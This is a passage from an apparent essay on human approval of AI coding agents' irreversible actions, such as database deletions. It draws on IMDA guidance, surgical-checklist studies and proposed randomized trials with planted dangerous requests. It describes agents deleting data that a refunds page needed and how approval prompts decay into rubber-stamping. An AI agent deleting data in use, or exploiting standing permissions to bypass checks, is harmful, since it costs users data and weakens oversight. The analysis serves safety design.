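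Both sets of guidance specify who must approve the deletion, but neither gives that person a threshold for refusing it. A tired operator could follow either one on Monday, click "approve" and lose the refunds data. A go/no-go checklist could add the missing threshold.

IMDA does advise keeping requests short and making the risk clear, and says the organisation can require a written reason for high-risk actions. It describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. For Monday's request, the most useful explanation would have been that the refunds page had read from orders_old that morning. By default, approval of a shell command in CodeBuddy is permanent for that project or command, so an operator who carefully approved one deletion could also have given standing permission for others.

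IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or a fast response may indicate rubber-stamping. A rejection rate means little unless the company knows how many of the requests were dangerous, as the figures from Claude Code showed. The company could learn more by occasionally sending a harmless test request that looks like a dangerous deletion and checking whether people reject it.

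### Surgical checklists and the problem of routine

Operators may learn to tick the boxes without checking anything. They already approve most prompts, and a checklist could simply make them slower to do so. The best-known evidence on this comes from surgery, but the results conflict.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, although staff did not complete every item. Researchers still debate whether the improvement came from the checklist itself or from a change in the hospitals' culture when they adopted it.

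Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the death rate, which was 0.71% before adoption, did not fall significantly. With that many operations, the study could have missed a fall in deaths of about a tenth, but a fall of almost half, as in the eight hospitals, would have been obvious.

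The checklist may have failed in Ontario because staff did not really use it, as Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, argued in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In an article published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's method, though they had a stake in the checklist's success.

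Other hospitals have had mixed results too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell by about half, but deaths and most other types of infection did not clearly change.

The Ontario result is more relevant to a company that plans to impose a checklist on all its operators, because it shows what can happen when an organisation requires a checklist and relies on people to report using it. An operator's checklist is partly protected against this because software can look for the restored copy and check when the credential expires, so a tick alone isn't enough. The list also has six items instead of 19, and operators would need it only a few times a day.

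Haynes and colleagues' checklist was meant to improve communication within a surgical team, and some of the benefit may have come from nurses and surgeons talking to each other before the first cut. An operator working alone would not get that benefit. For the most serious deletions, a company could have a colleague answer the checklist questions, which would also bring in someone with no stake in finishing the task.

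Even a good checklist may not last. McCammon listed more than a dozen avalanche aids in his 2025 talk and said that such methods don't last. He also pointed out that nobody studies their failures, so designers can't improve them. A company that adopts a checklist should therefore record every loss that follows a "go", along with the checklist answers behind that decision.

### A trial that counts prevented harm and blocked work

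Harmful deletions are too rare for a small trial to show whether a checklist prevents them. Suppose that one irreversible action in 1,000 does serious harm and that a checklist halves this rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 irreversible actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 0.8% of all agent actions are irreversible, each group would need almost six million agent actions, which only a large developer could observe.

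A smaller trial could use copies of real systems and plant the dangerous requests. Researchers would randomly assign operators to get ordinary permission prompts, the same prompts with a one-minute pause, or the checklist. The pause group is needed because any interruption might make people look more closely, and without that comparison researchers would attribute the effect to the checklist.

Each operator might see eight safe deletions and one dangerous one, placed at random. If operators stop 14% of the dangerous deletions with ordinary prompts, roughly as in Anthropic's study of testers, and 40% with the checklist, about 42 operators per group would be enough to detect the difference. Each group's 336 safe deletions would be just enough to detect a rise in wrongly blocked work from 3% to 8% if every answer were independent. Since one person's answers tend to be similar, 100 operators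 per group would be better.

The operators should work on copies of their own systems, with a deadline and a bonus they lose if the wrong data disappears, so that commitment and familiarity can affect their decisions. People who have never seen the checklist should write the dangerous requests, and some of those requests should show only one sign, as Tuesday's mistaken deletion did. Otherwise the trial would test whether operators using the checklist can find the signs its designers put there.

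As with the avalanche tools, the results should include both the share of dangerous deletions the checklist stops and the share of safe ones it stops. If it stops 80% of dangerous deletions and 20% of safe ones, the relative-risk formula gives 16, meaning the deletions it stops are about 16 times as risky as those it allows. If it stops 67% of the safe ones instead, the ratio is about 2. Researchers should also record how long each blocked deletion took to resolve, because a half-hour delay does less harm than abandoning the task.

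The delay is worthwhile only if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is dangerous, and the checklist stops 60% of the dangerous ones but delays 67% of the safe ones at a cost of $50 each. The delays then cost an average of about $33.50 per deletion. If a harmful deletion costs $1 million, the checklist prevents an average of $600 in losses per deletion. If it costs $20,000, the checklist prevents only $12, and the company would do better without it. The checklist breaks even when a harmful deletion costs about $56,000. A company could use its own figures to decide which databases need the checklist.

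A trial lasting one afternoon can't show whether operators still read the questions after six months. To find out, a large company could introduce the checklist to its teams in random order over a year and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Losses would be rare, so the company could also count how often people restore deleted data or undo an agent's change. It should check for new standing permissions too, because if operators use them to avoid the checklist, blocked deletions will fall even though the danger has grown.
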